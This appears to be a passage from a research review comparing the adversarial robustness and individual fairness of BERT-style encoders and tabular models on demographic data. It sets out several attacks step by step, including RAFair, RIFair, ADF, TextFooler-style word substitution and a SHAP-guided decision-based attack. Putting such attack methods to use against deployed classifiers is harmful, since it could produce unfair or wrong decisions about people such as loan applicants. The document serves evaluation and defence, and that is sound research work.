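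Results for TabTransformer do not fill this gap, because it shares BERT's attention mechanism but not its pretraining on text. Its resistance to an attack would not show how language pretraining affects robustness, and BERT might withstand an attack that defeats TabTransformer.

Tests on tabular models also miss a weakness that only text models have, which is sensitivity to wording. Boosted trees receive only the value of the occupation column, so writing "profession" instead of "occupation" has no effect on them. BERT receives that word as part of its input, so the change could alter its prediction. An attacker who alters the facts before serialisation threatens both kinds of model, but PGD cannot search for such changes directly in BERT's case, because the ages 39 and 40 become different word pieces with no values in between and the gradient does not pass back through the template to the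 original number. A search like MOEVA, which needs only the model's outputs, could attack both kinds of model with the same altered rows.

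## The study that ranked BERT above six other networks

Xuran Li and colleagues ranked BERT above six other networks in one of the three versions of their study. The April 2024 version covers only simple neural networks on tabular data. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* adds BERT and contains the ranking. The 2026 version, for the data-mining conference KDD, leaves out the tabular models and compares BERT with three related encoders. In all three, Li and colleagues look for small changes that make a prediction wrong or make it differ between two people who should be treated alike.

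### One requirement for accuracy and fairness

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness*, called their standard "robust accurate fairness". They later renamed it robust individual fairness. A model f meets it for a record v with true label y if

D(y, f(v′)) ≤ K · d(v + δ, v′) for every permitted perturbation δ and every v′ in I(v + δ).

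Here I(v + δ) contains the altered record and every record that differs from it only in sensitive attributes. D measures how far a prediction is from the label, d measures how far apart two records are, and K is a constant.

Li and colleagues prove that a model meeting this standard is both robust and individually fair. The altered record belongs to its own set of counterparts, and its distance from itself is zero. The right-hand side is then zero, so the prediction for the altered record must equal y. For any other counterpart, the triangle inequality gives

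D(f(v + δ), f(v′)) ≤ D(f(v + δ), y) + D(y, f(v′)) ≤ 0 + K · d(v + δ, v′),

which is the general form of individual fairness. The reverse is also true. If f(v + δ) = y, replacing f(v + δ) with y in the fairness condition gives back the original definition. Robust individual fairness is therefore exactly the two older requirements combined, and a model that breaks either one fails it.

The standard requires a model to predict the original person's true label for every counterpart. That is reasonable when only the recorded race changes, but harder to defend for age, which Li and colleagues treated as sensitive on all four of their datasets. With two genders, 71 ages and five races, each Adult record has 710 versions. One of them may be a teenager with the job, degree and marriage of a 50-year-old, and a model counts as unfair if it predicts a lower income for the teenager.

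With two classes, a record and one counterpart can produce four outcomes:

| | Counterpart's prediction correct | Counterpart's prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Record's prediction correct** | True fair | True biased |
| **Record's prediction wrong** | False biased | False fair |

The 2026 version replaces "true" and "false" with "robust" and "unrobust". An ordinary robustness test doesn't include the counterpart, so a true biased result passes it. A false fair result passes an individual fairness test because the two predictions agree, even though both are wrong.

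### The first version: gradient attacks on tables

RAFair is a white-box attack from April 2024 that can target any of the three bad outcomes. It works because the same change to two records can raise the model's loss on one and lower it on the other.

1. The program groups the test records into clusters and draws starting records from them.
2. For each record, it picks the counterpart with the largest gradient and calculates the gradient of the loss for both.
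3. It compares the two gradients column by column. Where the signs match, a change in that column moves both losses in the same direction. Where they differ, the losses move in opposite directions.
4. For a false fair outcome, it changes the columns with matching signs so that both losses rise. For a biased outcome, it changes the columns with opposite signs, so that the loss rises on one record and falls on the other.
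5. It takes a small step, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

Suppose raising weekly hours increases the loss on a man's record but reduces it on a woman's otherwise identical record. RAFair can then raise the hours to push the man's prediction towards an error, or lower them to push the woman's towards one.

Li and colleagues attacked fully connected networks with six layers, trained on Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records. They used 200 starting records per attack and 20 steps of size 0.01. These are the averages over the four datasets:

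| | Correct | Individually fair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 88.3% | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| APGD, an improved form of PGD | 43.4% | 59.3% | 39.4% |
| ADF, an attack on fairness | 68.4% | 58.2% | 46.9% |
| RAFair aiming for true biased | 95.7% | 70.1% | 66.9% |
| RAFair aiming for false fair | 37.0% | 71.2% | 27.7% |
| RAFair with all three aims | 32.7% | 42.4% | 22.4% |

When RAFair aimed for true biased outcomes, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 95.7% while individual fairness fell. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have thought the altered data were an improvement. The 22.4% in the last row should be compared with the starting point, since more than a quarter of the records failed the joint standard before any attack.

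Li and colleagues then ran the method in reverse, changing the attacked records so that both losses fell. This raised the share of correct and fair results from 22.4% to 80.8%, above the 71.8% for the original data. But this is not a usable defence, because it calculates the loss from each record's true label, and a bank deciding on a loan doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay.

### How ADF looks for unfair pairs

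Li and colleagues also used ADF, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder, to test BERT's individual fairness. ADF looks for two records that differ only in a sensitive attribute and get different predictions. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a two-phase search.

The global phase starts from a real record. The program tries every other value of the sensitive attribute and stops if the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same, the program takes the counterpart whose output differs most from the original's and compares the two records' gradients. Where the gradients for a non-sensitive column have the same sign, it shifts that column by one unit in the direction that increases both losses, and pulls back any value that leaves the column's range. Both records move towards the decision boundary,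 and the search succeeds if one crosses it before the other. The program repeats this for up to ten rounds.

The local phase starts from each unfair pair and searches for similar ones. The program is now more likely to change columns that barely affect the output, because changing them should keep the two predictions different. It picks column i with a probability proportional to 1/(|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|), where g and g′ are the gradients for the two records, and raises or lowers the value at random.

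In an example from Adult, the global phase raised a man's weekly hours from 40 to 41 and shifted several category codes by one. Changing only the sex in the resulting record then changed the model's prediction. The local phase moved the hours back to 40 and found a second unfair pair. Category codes have no natural order, so a shift of one can turn an occupation into an unrelated one. The program also replaced a missing country of origin with a real country. *Latent Imitator (2023)*, which proposes a rival method, objects that searches like ADF do not guarantee that the records they generate are legitimate or natural.

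Zhang and colleagues ran the global phase from 1,000 starting records on a six-layer network trained on the Adult dataset. It found an unfair pair for 334 of those records when the sensitive attribute was gender, 456 when it was race and 658 when it was age. The gender search produced 47,644 unfair records when the local phase was added. That total depends on how long the search runs and is a poor measure of how many real people a model would treat unfairly.

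Zhang and colleagues also tried ADF on online comments, using two older types of text network, LSTM and GRU. Words have no "next unit", so the program replaces a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. In one comment it replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", which changes whom the comment is about. Before any of these nearest-neighbour replacements, one LSTM classified 117 of 1,000 Wikipedia comments differently when the program swapped the ethnic term.

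### The second version: BERT against six networks

In *Perturbation Effects*, Li and colleagues compared seven networks on the Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and ACSEmployment datasets. The multilayer perceptron, Wide and Deep, DeepFM, AutoInt and TabTransformer took the table columns directly as input. BERT and a plain Transformer received each record as text generated from a template.

Besides FGSM and ADF, they used a new attack called RIFair. It counts as successful if it breaks either accuracy or individual fairness, and it makes the same change to a record and its counterpart, as in the example of the 16-year-old girl whose school grade and age it altered. The table gives the main attack success rates, where lower is better for the model:

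| Attack | Failure it aims for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Wrong prediction | BERT 26.6%, AutoInt 50.2%, multilayer perceptron 98.6% |
| ADF | Unfair prediction | BERT 8.6%, AutoInt 17.1%, multilayer perceptron 25.4% |
| RIFair | Either | BERT 22.9%, AutoInt 57.5%, plain Transformer 94.1%, Wide and Deep 99.5% |

BERT's lead is large on all three measures. FGSM and ADF each succeeded about half as often against BERT as against AutoInt, and RIFair succeeded less than half as often. A small change could make nearly any of Wide and Deep's predictions wrong or unfair.

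BERT's joint failure rate under RIFair, 22.9%, is too low to be consistent with its 26.6% failure rate under FGSM, a simpler attack. Whenever FGSM makes BERT's prediction wrong, BERT also fails the joint standard, so the joint rate should be at least 26.6% under the same budget and way of counting. Either RIFair missed failures that FGSM found, or the two attacks worked under different limits. A correction of a few points would barely narrow the gap between 22.9% and 99.5%, but the gap would mean less if the attacks work better on numbers than on words.

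### What the plain Transformer rules out

The plain Transformer is the most useful comparison in the study because, like BERT, it was given the records as sentences. RIFair succeeded against it 94.1% of the time, about four times as often as against BERT and far more often than against AutoInt, which does not take text input. Text input and an attention mechanism are therefore not enough to explain BERT's result, since the plain Transformer has both.

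That leaves pretraining as the obvious candidate explanation. "USA" and "United States" appear many times in similar contexts in BERT's pretraining text, so BERT may give them similar vectors. A network trained only on census templates has had no chance to learn that the two are equivalent, so an unfamiliar synonym could shift its prediction in any direction.

The experiment does not prove that pretraining explains BERT's ranking. A Transformer trained from scratch on one dataset is often much smaller than BERT, with a vocabulary drawn from that dataset. Its size or the way it handles words it has never seen could also affect the results. To isolate pretraining, researchers would have to train BERT's own network from random weights on the same records and attack it in the same way. None of the seven models provides this control. The comparison supports a claim about BERT as a whole, but it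 gives little basis for crediting any single part of it.

### The third version: four encoders on text

Li and colleagues dropped the tabular models in the 2026 version, so *Perturbation Effects* is still the only evidence for ranking BERT above them. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 on Bias in Bios, Jigsaw comments, SST-2 film reviews and Adult. A generative model, Qwen2.5, wrote out the Adult records as text.

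They also redesigned RIFair as a black-box attack on words:

1. The program finds sensitive words from a fixed list, such as "he" or the name of a religion, and replaces them with alternatives to create a counterpart. "He is a nurse" becomes "she is a nurse".
2. It ranks the other words by importance, much as TextFooler does.
3. Starting with the most important word, it tries a set of approved substitutes in the original text and, separately, in the counterpart.
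4. For each text, it keeps only the substitutes that give the highest and lowest confidence. This leaves four possible pairs, which it scores.
5. It keeps the best pair if that improves on the previous best, and stops as soon as it reaches the outcome it was aiming for.

The score, which the program tries to make as low as possible, has the form

J = a · L(f(v), y) + a′ · L(f(v′), y) + b · gap(f(v), f(v′)),

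where L is the loss. The weights set the aim. With a = 1, a′ = −1 and b = −1, the program protects the prediction for the original, damages the one for the counterpart and widens the gap, which leads to a robust biased outcome. With a = a′ = −1 and b = 1, it damages both and keeps them close together, which leads to an unrobust fair one. For an unrobust biased outcome, a = −1, a′ = 1 and b = −1.

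Li and colleagues report resistance rates, so a higher rate is better. They limited every attack to the 20 most important words of each text and applied the same test of meaning to all substitutes.

| Encoder | Accuracy under TextFooler | Fairness under ADF | Both under RIFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.977 | 0.592 |
| RoBERTa | 0.700 | 0.974 | 0.580 |
| DistilBERT | 0.717 | 0.973 | 0.574 |
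| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.704 | 0.972 | 0.605 |

A second fairness attack, MAFT, gave almost the same results as ADF, including 0.977 for BERT.

The table shows that four encoders with different pretraining recipes are about equally easy to attack. DistilBERT, the smallest, does no worse than the others against TextFooler. A different model does best in each column, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of measure decides which model looks best. The differences are too small to support that conclusion. The four joint rates lie within about three points of each other, and if each came from 1,000 texts, chance could easily produce such a spread.

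BERT's score of 0.713 means that TextFooler succeeded on 28.7% of the texts, far below the 86.6% that Jin and colleagues found on short film reviews. The word limit and stricter choice of synonyms probably explain much of the difference, as they did when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters.

The near-perfect fairness scores are less reassuring than they look. When Li and colleagues used RIFair on BERT with each of its three aims, they found many more unfair pairs:

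| RIFair's aim | Accuracy | Individual fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust biased | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.766 |
| Unrobust fair | 0.700 | 0.958 | 0.698 |
| Unrobust biased | 0.710 | 0.799 | 0.710 |

ADF broke individual fairness for only 2.3% of BERT's inputs, whereas RIFair did so for 17.6% or 20.1% when it targeted a biased outcome. For this test, Li and colleagues had replaced ADF's gradients with TextFooler's word ranking, and this version appears to be a weak attack. The 8.6% that *Perturbation Effects* reports for BERT under ADF may also understate how often a determined attacker could produce an unfair result.

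### A reversal between the versions

*Perturbation Effects* found that RIFair broke fairness more easily than accuracy, but the 2026 version found the reverse. In the test of RIFair's three aims, the attack made BERT's predictions wrong for up to 30% of inputs and unfair for at most about 20%. In a separate test on Bias in Bios, it made predictions wrong for 43.7% of inputs and unfair for at most 34.5%.

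The data are a more likely explanation for the difference than the new freedom to edit the two texts separately, which cannot be the cause because it makes unfair outcomes easier to produce. *Perturbation Effects* used four tables, and on Bank Marketing it treated age as the sensitive attribute. The 2026 version used mostly ordinary text, and its list of sensitive words covers gender, sexuality, religion, race and disability but not age. Age predicts many outcomes in these tables, so two records that differ by 40 years may start with quite different probabilities, and a small perturbation can then put them in different classes. Changing "he" to "she" in a film review is unlikely to have such an effect. Whatever the reason, neither result is a general fact about BERT.

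### Checking that substitutes mean the same

The cosine similarity test that TextFooler applies to substitutes works badly for facts about people. "China" and "Guangzhou" score as similar because they appear in similar texts, though Guangzhou is a city in China. "Cambodia" and "Kampuchea" name the same country but can fall below the threshold.

In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues instead used an entailment filter. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in the texts and had Qwen2.5 propose 10 to 20 substitutes for each. A version of DeBERTa-v3 trained to judge whether one statement follows from another then compared the text before and after each swap, in both directions. The filter multiplies the two probabilities:

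S = P(original entails edited) × P(edited entails original),

and it accepts the substitute if S is at least 0.8. Checking both directions matters. A person from Guangzhou is from China, but a person from China need not be from Guangzhou, so the second probability is low and the filter rejects the swap. Among substitutes that passed a cosine test but failed this one, the average value of S was only 0.08.

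On Adult, the four encoders' average joint resistance rose from 0.513 with a cosine filter to 0.694 with the entailment filter set to the same threshold, and BERT's rose from 0.560 to 0.701. The average failure rate fell from 48.7% to 30.6%, so more than a third of the apparent failures disappeared when substitutes had to keep their meaning. In many of those cases, the attack had probably changed the facts and the model was right to change its answer. Others may have been genuine failures that the attack no longer found because the stricter filter left it fewer substitutes to try.

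The edited records also scored much higher for meaning, with an average S of 0.978 against 0.330, though this is partly circular because the filter selects for S. A separate rating on a scale from 0 to 5 rose from 3.42 to 4.60, but Qwen2.5 both proposed the substitutes and gave the ratings, so ratings by people would be better evidence.

An altered text can keep its meaning and still read unnaturally. Some of the published Adult examples contain phrases that no clerk or applicant would write, such as "28 years of age years old" and "no capital gain manifestation". These examples still expose a flaw in the model, but they are a poor guide to how often it would fail on records that people submit.

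### Different wording for the two records

One of these examples concerns a 28-year-old Black woman with a ninth-grade education who works in protective services. The model correctly predicts an income below $50,000 for her and for the same record with her race changed to American Indian. In the first record, RIFair then replaces "Female" with "Lady" and "United-States" with "USA". In the second, it replaces them with "Feminine" and "United States". The model now predicts a high income only for the Black woman.

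Li and colleagues count this as unfair because the two texts still state the same facts apart from race. But the texts also differ in wording, so a model that ignored race could fail in the same way if it reacted differently to "Lady" and "USA" than to "Feminine" and "United States". To find out how much race contributes, one could run the same attack on two copies of a single record, with no sensitive attribute changed. Any remaining failures would be due to wording alone.

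Li and colleagues came closest to such a control when they forced RIFair to make identical substitutions in both texts. Averaged over the four encoders, robust biased outcomes fell from 18.0% to 7.9% and unrobust biased ones from 19.5% to 6.5%. Unrobust fair outcomes, where both predictions are wrong, hardly changed (24.7% and 22.0%). Most of the unfairness the attack found therefore depends on describing the two people differently. Under identical edits, BERT gave robust biased outcomes for 7.9% of inputs and unrobust biased ones for 6.2%. These figures are better evidence that the sensitive attribute itself affects predictions.

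Li and colleagues interpret the larger figures as evidence of failures that identical edits do not reveal. This interpretation has some merit, because real applicants describe themselves in different words, and a decision that depends on whether someone writes "USA" is arbitrary. It becomes a fairness problem between groups if one group tends to use the wording that the model handles worse, but these experiments do not measure whether that happens.

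### Retraining on attacked examples

Li and colleagues also tested a defence on Bias in Bios. They ran RIFair on 1,000 biographies from the training set, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained each encoder. They then attacked the retrained models on test biographies.

| Outcome | BERT before | BERT after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust biased | 24.9% | 13.8% | 25.9% | 13.5% |
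| Unrobust fair | 43.7% | 31.7% | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Unrobust biased | 34.5% | 14.9% | 31.5% | 15.5% |

Retraining roughly halved both kinds of biased outcome. It reduced unrobust fair outcomes less, and RIFair could still make BERT misjudge a person's occupation, whatever their gender, in almost a third of cases. All four encoders improved on all three measures, and the gains are sizeable for 1,000 extra source texts.

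The study tested the retrained models with the same attack that had produced their new training data, using substitutes from the same generator and filter. The models may have become more robust only to these particular synonyms and remain just as vulnerable to misspellings or paraphrases. The comparison also covers only failure rates, so it doesn't show whether retraining reduced accuracy on unaltered biographies.

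## Comparisons that found no advantage for language models

Li and colleagues ranked BERT above six other networks, but other teams that tested language models and tabular models under the same disturbances did not find the language models consistently more robust. Very little of this work covers BERT-style models on demographic tables. One experiment attacks a BERT-style model on tables, but only two of its five datasets describe people. Most of the other experiments test generative models, often with random noise, rewritten records or data from a new place rather than a deliberate attack.

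### An attack that beat every model

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attacked RoBERTa and six tabular models. Their attack sees only the predicted class, not the probabilities. It chooses which columns to change with SHAP values, which split a prediction into a contribution from each column:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the model's average output and φᵢ is the amount by which column i moves the output for this row.

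1. The program calculates the SHAP values for a row and picks columns to change at random, favouring those with large contributions.
2. It shifts numbers by random amounts and swaps categories for other valid ones, making larger and larger changes until the predicted class flips.
3. It searches between the last row with a correct prediction and the first with a wrong one, halving the gap each time, to get close to the point where the prediction flips.
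4. It moves the columns back towards their original values one at a time and keeps each move that leaves the prediction wrong.

The datasets cover credit card applications, survival on the Titanic, forest types, the tilt of a balance scale and finished games of tic-tac-toe. The table gives attack success rates and, for comparison, accuracy on the credit data.

| Model | Credit accuracy before | Credit | Forest | Other three |
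|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 80.3% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 82.1% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Random forest | 80.9% | 95.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 76.9% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 74.8% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 78.4% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 100% |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa is clearly vulnerable to changes in a table, but the attack nearly always succeeds, so its success rate cannot rank the models. The remaining differences are about two points and are inconsistent across datasets. RoBERTa was the easiest model to fool on the credit data and the second hardest on the forest data. The number of steps the attack needed gives no consistent ranking either. On the balance-scale data it needed an average of 3.9 steps for RoBERTa and 7.2 for CatBoost, but on tic-tac-toe it needed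 5.2 for RoBERTa and 3.9 for CatBoost.

A weaker attack can show differences in robustness between models. Kazoom and colleagues report that an earlier attack on the credit data, by Agarwal and Ratha, succeeded against 32.4% of a decision tree's predictions and 86.1% of a linear support vector machine's.

The results table also omits the size of the changes. Kazoom and colleagues designed the attack to find small changes, but they report only accuracy, success rate and the number of steps, so a reader cannot tell whether the attack slightly altered an applicant's income or replaced most of the application. They allowed up to ten steps of size 0.1, which is enough to move a value across its whole range if the columns run from 0 to 1. A model that failed only after large changes would be safer in practice than one that failed after a tiny change, but the attack's success rate would be 100%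 against both.

On two of the datasets, the attack may also count correct predictions as failures, because its edits can change the right answer. Making the left weight heavier can change which way a balance scale tilts, and moving a piece in a finished game of tic-tac-toe can change who won.

Kazoom and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, and every attack succeeded. This means little, because the model classified only 29.6% of the Titanic passengers correctly before the attack, while random guessing between the two classes would get about 50%. On tic-tac-toe, also a two-class task, it scored 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 77.5%, slightly better than XGBoost's 77.2%. Either the experimenters mixed up the class labels or the untrained classification layer happened to reverse the classes.

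### Corrupted labels and noisy inputs

In *LIFT*, an earlier study of generative models, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) wrote table rows as sentences and fine-tuned GPT-J and a small version of GPT-3 on them. They then replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones to see how much the models' accuracy fell. Each cell gives accuracy with clean labels, then with 20% of the labels corrupted.

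| Dataset | GPT-3 | GPT-J | Multilayer perceptron | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 57.2 → 55.7 | 49.8 → 45.4 | 56.3 → 55.3 | 52.9 → 50.2 | 52.5 → 48.1 |
| Faulty digital display | 68.0 → 66.7 | 67.3 → 47.0 | 72.0 → 69.0 | 63.0 → 69.0 | 65.0 → 62.0 |
| Two crescents of points | 99.8 → 94.3 | 99.6 → 79.9 | 99.8 → 99.5 | 99.8 → 99.5 | 99.8 → 92.0 |

GPT-3 did about as well as the tabular models, while GPT-J lost 20 points on two of the datasets. The two language models differ from each other more than GPT-3 differs from the tree-based models, so these results are weak evidence about language models as a class. Every model lost less than five points on the contraceptive data, a survey of married women that is the closest of the datasets to a demographic task.

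One result favoured the language models. In tasks that require predicting a number, Dinh and colleagues gave 2% of the training examples wildly wrong values. Both GPT models were almost unaffected, while most of the other methods got much worse. When these outliers made up as much as 20% of the training examples, GPT-3 still matched a method designed to resist them, but GPT-J did not.

Adversarial changes to the inputs did far more harm, although Dinh and colleagues tested these only on images of handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness written out as text. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter images until they fooled a small image network, then gave the same images to other models. When each pixel could change by up to 1% of its range, a multilayer perceptron's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.8%, while GPT-3's fell from 98.2% to 44.9%. GPT-3 tolerated random noise of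 that size, so the direction of the changes mattered.

Even without an attacker, randomly adding or subtracting 1% at every pixel cut GPT-J's accuracy from 96.9% to 55.8%, while the perceptron's stayed at 98.1%. Training GPT-J on noisy images raised its accuracy on them to 94.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images by three points.

The way a language model reads numbers probably explains much of this. Dinh and colleagues note, about another experiment, that going from 0.98 to 0.99 changes one character, but going from 0.99 to 1.00 changes three. BERT also reads numbers as pieces of text, so it could have the same weakness. But an image has 784 numbers and a census record has only a handful, so we can't use the size of the effect on images to predict the effect on income data.

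### Renamed columns, new formats and new orders

Column names and column order can sway a language model but hardly affect a tree model. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured the difference on artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. They renamed the variables, shuffled them, rounded the numbers, switched the format from sentences to JSON (a standard layout of names and values), or reordered the examples. For each change they calculated

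sensitivity = |error after − error before| / error before.

Renaming variables, such as "X0" to "First_Variable", changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by as much as 82% when the model learned from ten examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples reduced the effect of renaming to 2.4% on the same kind of data, but changing the format after fine-tuning still shifted the error by up to 24%. A random forest's error changed by 0.01% when the variables or digits changed and by 0.15% when the rows changed, no more than it changes after retraining with a different random seed.

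The fine-tuning results are more relevant to BERT-style models, which are also fine-tuned, and they are less alarming than the 82%. In this experiment, the language model was less stable than the random forest but often more accurate. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an average error of about 0.12, compared with 0.48 for the forest. Even if the change of format had made it 24% worse, it would still have been much more accurate than the forest.

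Telling the model to ignore the order of the examples reduced the sensitivity from 69% to 44% with ten examples, but raised it from 2% to 6% with 500. Liu and colleagues also found that in Llama-3-8B, an open model, attention was greater on variables at the beginning and end of each example than on those in the middle. This may be why moving a column can change a prediction.

Current models' classifications also depend on how the input is formatted. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested seven models on 3,481 rows from ten datasets. Three were ordinary generative models, and four were "decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. None was fine-tuned on the datasets. Writing a row as a list, sentences, JSON or a table instead of a bare array changed 12% to 21% of each model's decisions, and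 shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23%. For every model, at least one of the rewrites changed the decision on roughly a third of the rows or more. Sending an identical request twice changed only 2% to 9% of decisions for the models with public weights.

Most of these changes cancel out in overall accuracy. Some models' scores moved by less than one point because about as many decisions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An individual applicant's loan could still depend on whether the bank's software writes a list or a sentence.

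Two papers report more favourable results on column order. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) reports that shuffling the columns of 32 tasks caused only a small drop in accuracy for TabuLa-8B, a generative model built for tables, and that it still outperformed the models it was compared with. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes CASE, a method that uses a language model to turn rows into vectors. Its average accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points around 81.0% across five column orders. These results are good evidence that column order has little effect on average accuracy, but individual predictions may still have changed.

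Confidence can help identify unstable decisions. Zhang and colleagues looked at the quarter of rows about which each model was most confident. For Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, rewriting the table changed 0.9% of its decisions on those rows. For GPT-6 Luna, a generative model whose confidence they estimated by asking it ten times, the figure was 20.2%. With a model like Jev, a bank could send the less certain cases to a person.

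Some of these weaknesses cannot affect BERT. Reversing the list of possible answers changed 23% of the row decisions made by GPT-6 Luna Decisions, another decision model, almost always to the answer now listed first. A fine-tuned BERT model receives no such list, but column order can still affect it because it receives the position of every word.

Developers can remove the dependence on column order by changing the model. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Great on Tabular Prediction*, built TP-BERTa from RoBERTa. A small attention module merges each column's name and value into one vector, and the main network receives these vectors without position information, so column order has no effect. TP-BERTa also replaces the digits of a number with one of 256 "magnitude" tokens, multiplied by the number itself, and training keeps the tokens for neighbouring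 ranges similar. This should give 39 and 40 more similar representations than they have in ordinary BERT. Renaming a column would still change the input.

Some models built for tables are also sensitive to column order. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares each model's best and worst accuracy over 15 column orders. The median gap was 2.7 points for TabPFN and 1.5 for the second version of TabICL, and the largest gaps on any dataset were 8.0 and 5.3 points. Tree models are the safer choice if column order is likely to vary, since tabular transformers may be sensitive to it.

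All these experiments used ordinary or random rewrites, but an attacker could search for the most damaging one. *The Power of Order* (2026) introduces a method that does this for generative models answering questions about tables. The reordered tables contained the same information but consistently made the answers worse. In a lending system, the bank usually fixes the template and column order, so an applicant cannot exploit them. The greater risk is that a software update or database merger changes the format after training.

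### Missing columns

Sometimes part of the record disappears. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, trained models on complete tables, then removed columns from the test data and filled the gaps with the average or most common value. This experiment favours some language models. On four two-class tasks, including one on credit, these were the relative losses in accuracy:

| Model | 40% of columns missing | 80% missing | All missing |
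|---|---|---|---|
| TabLLM (language model adapted to tables) | 4.2% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| UniPredict (language model adapted to tables) | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Llama3-8B (general language model) | 11.8% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| CatBoost | 10.5% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| XGBoost | 21.8% | 32.8% | 37.5% |
| TabTransformer | 4.4% | 13.3% | 20.3% |

UniPredict and TabLLM also had the best average ranks for accuracy across all the tests, ahead of CatBoost, while Llama3-8B was in the middle. Adapting a model to tables therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a language model. A small loss of accuracy does not by itself mean that a model performs well, since TabTransformer lost little but was the least accurate of the 24 models on complete two-class data.

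The table's last column gives results with every data column missing. All the test rows are then identical, so a model can only give the same answer to each. TabLLM nevertheless kept 92% of its original accuracy. It ranked ninth of 24 on the complete data, which suggests that it started out clearly better than always choosing the more common class and should have lost more. The text given to the language models may have retained information that the other models had lost, in which case their advantage with fewer missing columns is also doubtful. Cheng and colleagues did not test a BERT-style model.

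### Data from another place

A model can make errors even on complete, correctly formatted records if the people they describe differ from those in the training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) finds that models that are more accurate on data like their training data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, and that no model consistently beats the baselines.

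Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, included language models in a comparison on demographic data. They trained models on 20,000 people from one US state and tested them on people from another, for 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. The tasks, drawn from the American Community Survey, were to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The main difficulty was that the same characteristics predicted different outcomes in different states. For example, people with a given job and level of education might usually earn at least $50,000 in one state but not in another.

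Zeng and colleagues wrote each record out as sentences, used the language model e5-Mistral-7B to turn the text into a vector, and trained a small neural network on the vectors. This is similar to using BERT as an encoder, but e5-Mistral is more than 60 times the size of the smaller BERT, and they did not train its weights.

Among cases where the best method led by more than one point, this approach came first in 85% for income and 78% for moving house, but only 45% for health insurance. On the 500 hardest pairs of states for each task, giving a small network the language model's vectors instead of the table columns improved its score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, but lowered it for health insurance.

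These results are the best evidence here that pretraining on text can help with demographic tables, but the benefit depends on the task. They also concern natural differences between states, so they do not show that the model would resist an attacker.

A few local examples made the approach more reliable. When Zeng and colleagues trained the small network further on 32 labelled people from the new state, its score on the hardest health insurance cases rose by 5.4 points, ending 2.2 points above XGBoost's. Some of that lead may come from the extra data, because XGBoost was not trained on those 32 people, although every method used another 32 to choose its settings.

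## Why the comparisons may not be like for like

In the ranking by Li and colleagues, the RIFair attack succeeded against 22.9% of BERT's predictions, compared with 57.5% of AutoInt's and more than 90% for some other networks. BERT took sentences as input, while all but one of the other networks took columns of data, so the attacks had to change the two kinds of input in different ways. Some of BERT's advantage could come from that difference, from the data or from the choice of networks to compare.

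### What counts as one change

A perturbation budget means different things for a table and a text. The template that Li and colleagues published for the employment data has 99 fixed words and 16 slots for facts about the person. If each slot takes one word, the text has 115 words, so changing one fact alters 1/16 of the record (6.3%) but only 1/115 of the text (0.9%).

Editing one word can erase a whole fact or change only a filler word such as "the". The table shows how much this matters for different word budgets. The last two columns assume the attacker picks words at random.

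| Words edited | Share of the text | Most facts the attacker can change | Average facts changed at random | Chance of changing no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 11 | 9.6% | 11 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 17.4% | 16 | 2.8 | 4% |

Real attacks rank the words first, so they should do better than random. The 2026 version of the study sets a limit of twenty words, which would be enough to overwrite every fact in this template.

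Allowing the attacker to change one column or one word favors BERT, because most of its input is filler. Matching the budgets by percentage puts BERT at a disadvantage, because an attacker who may change 10% of the input can alter one column of the table but eleven words of the text, which could contain most of the record's facts. The edits also differ in size, since FGSM shifts every numerical column slightly, whereas a word edit can remove someone's age and leave the other facts unchanged.

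Researchers could avoid much of this problem by recording how many of the 16 facts each successful attack changed, then comparing all the models at one changed fact, at two, and so on.

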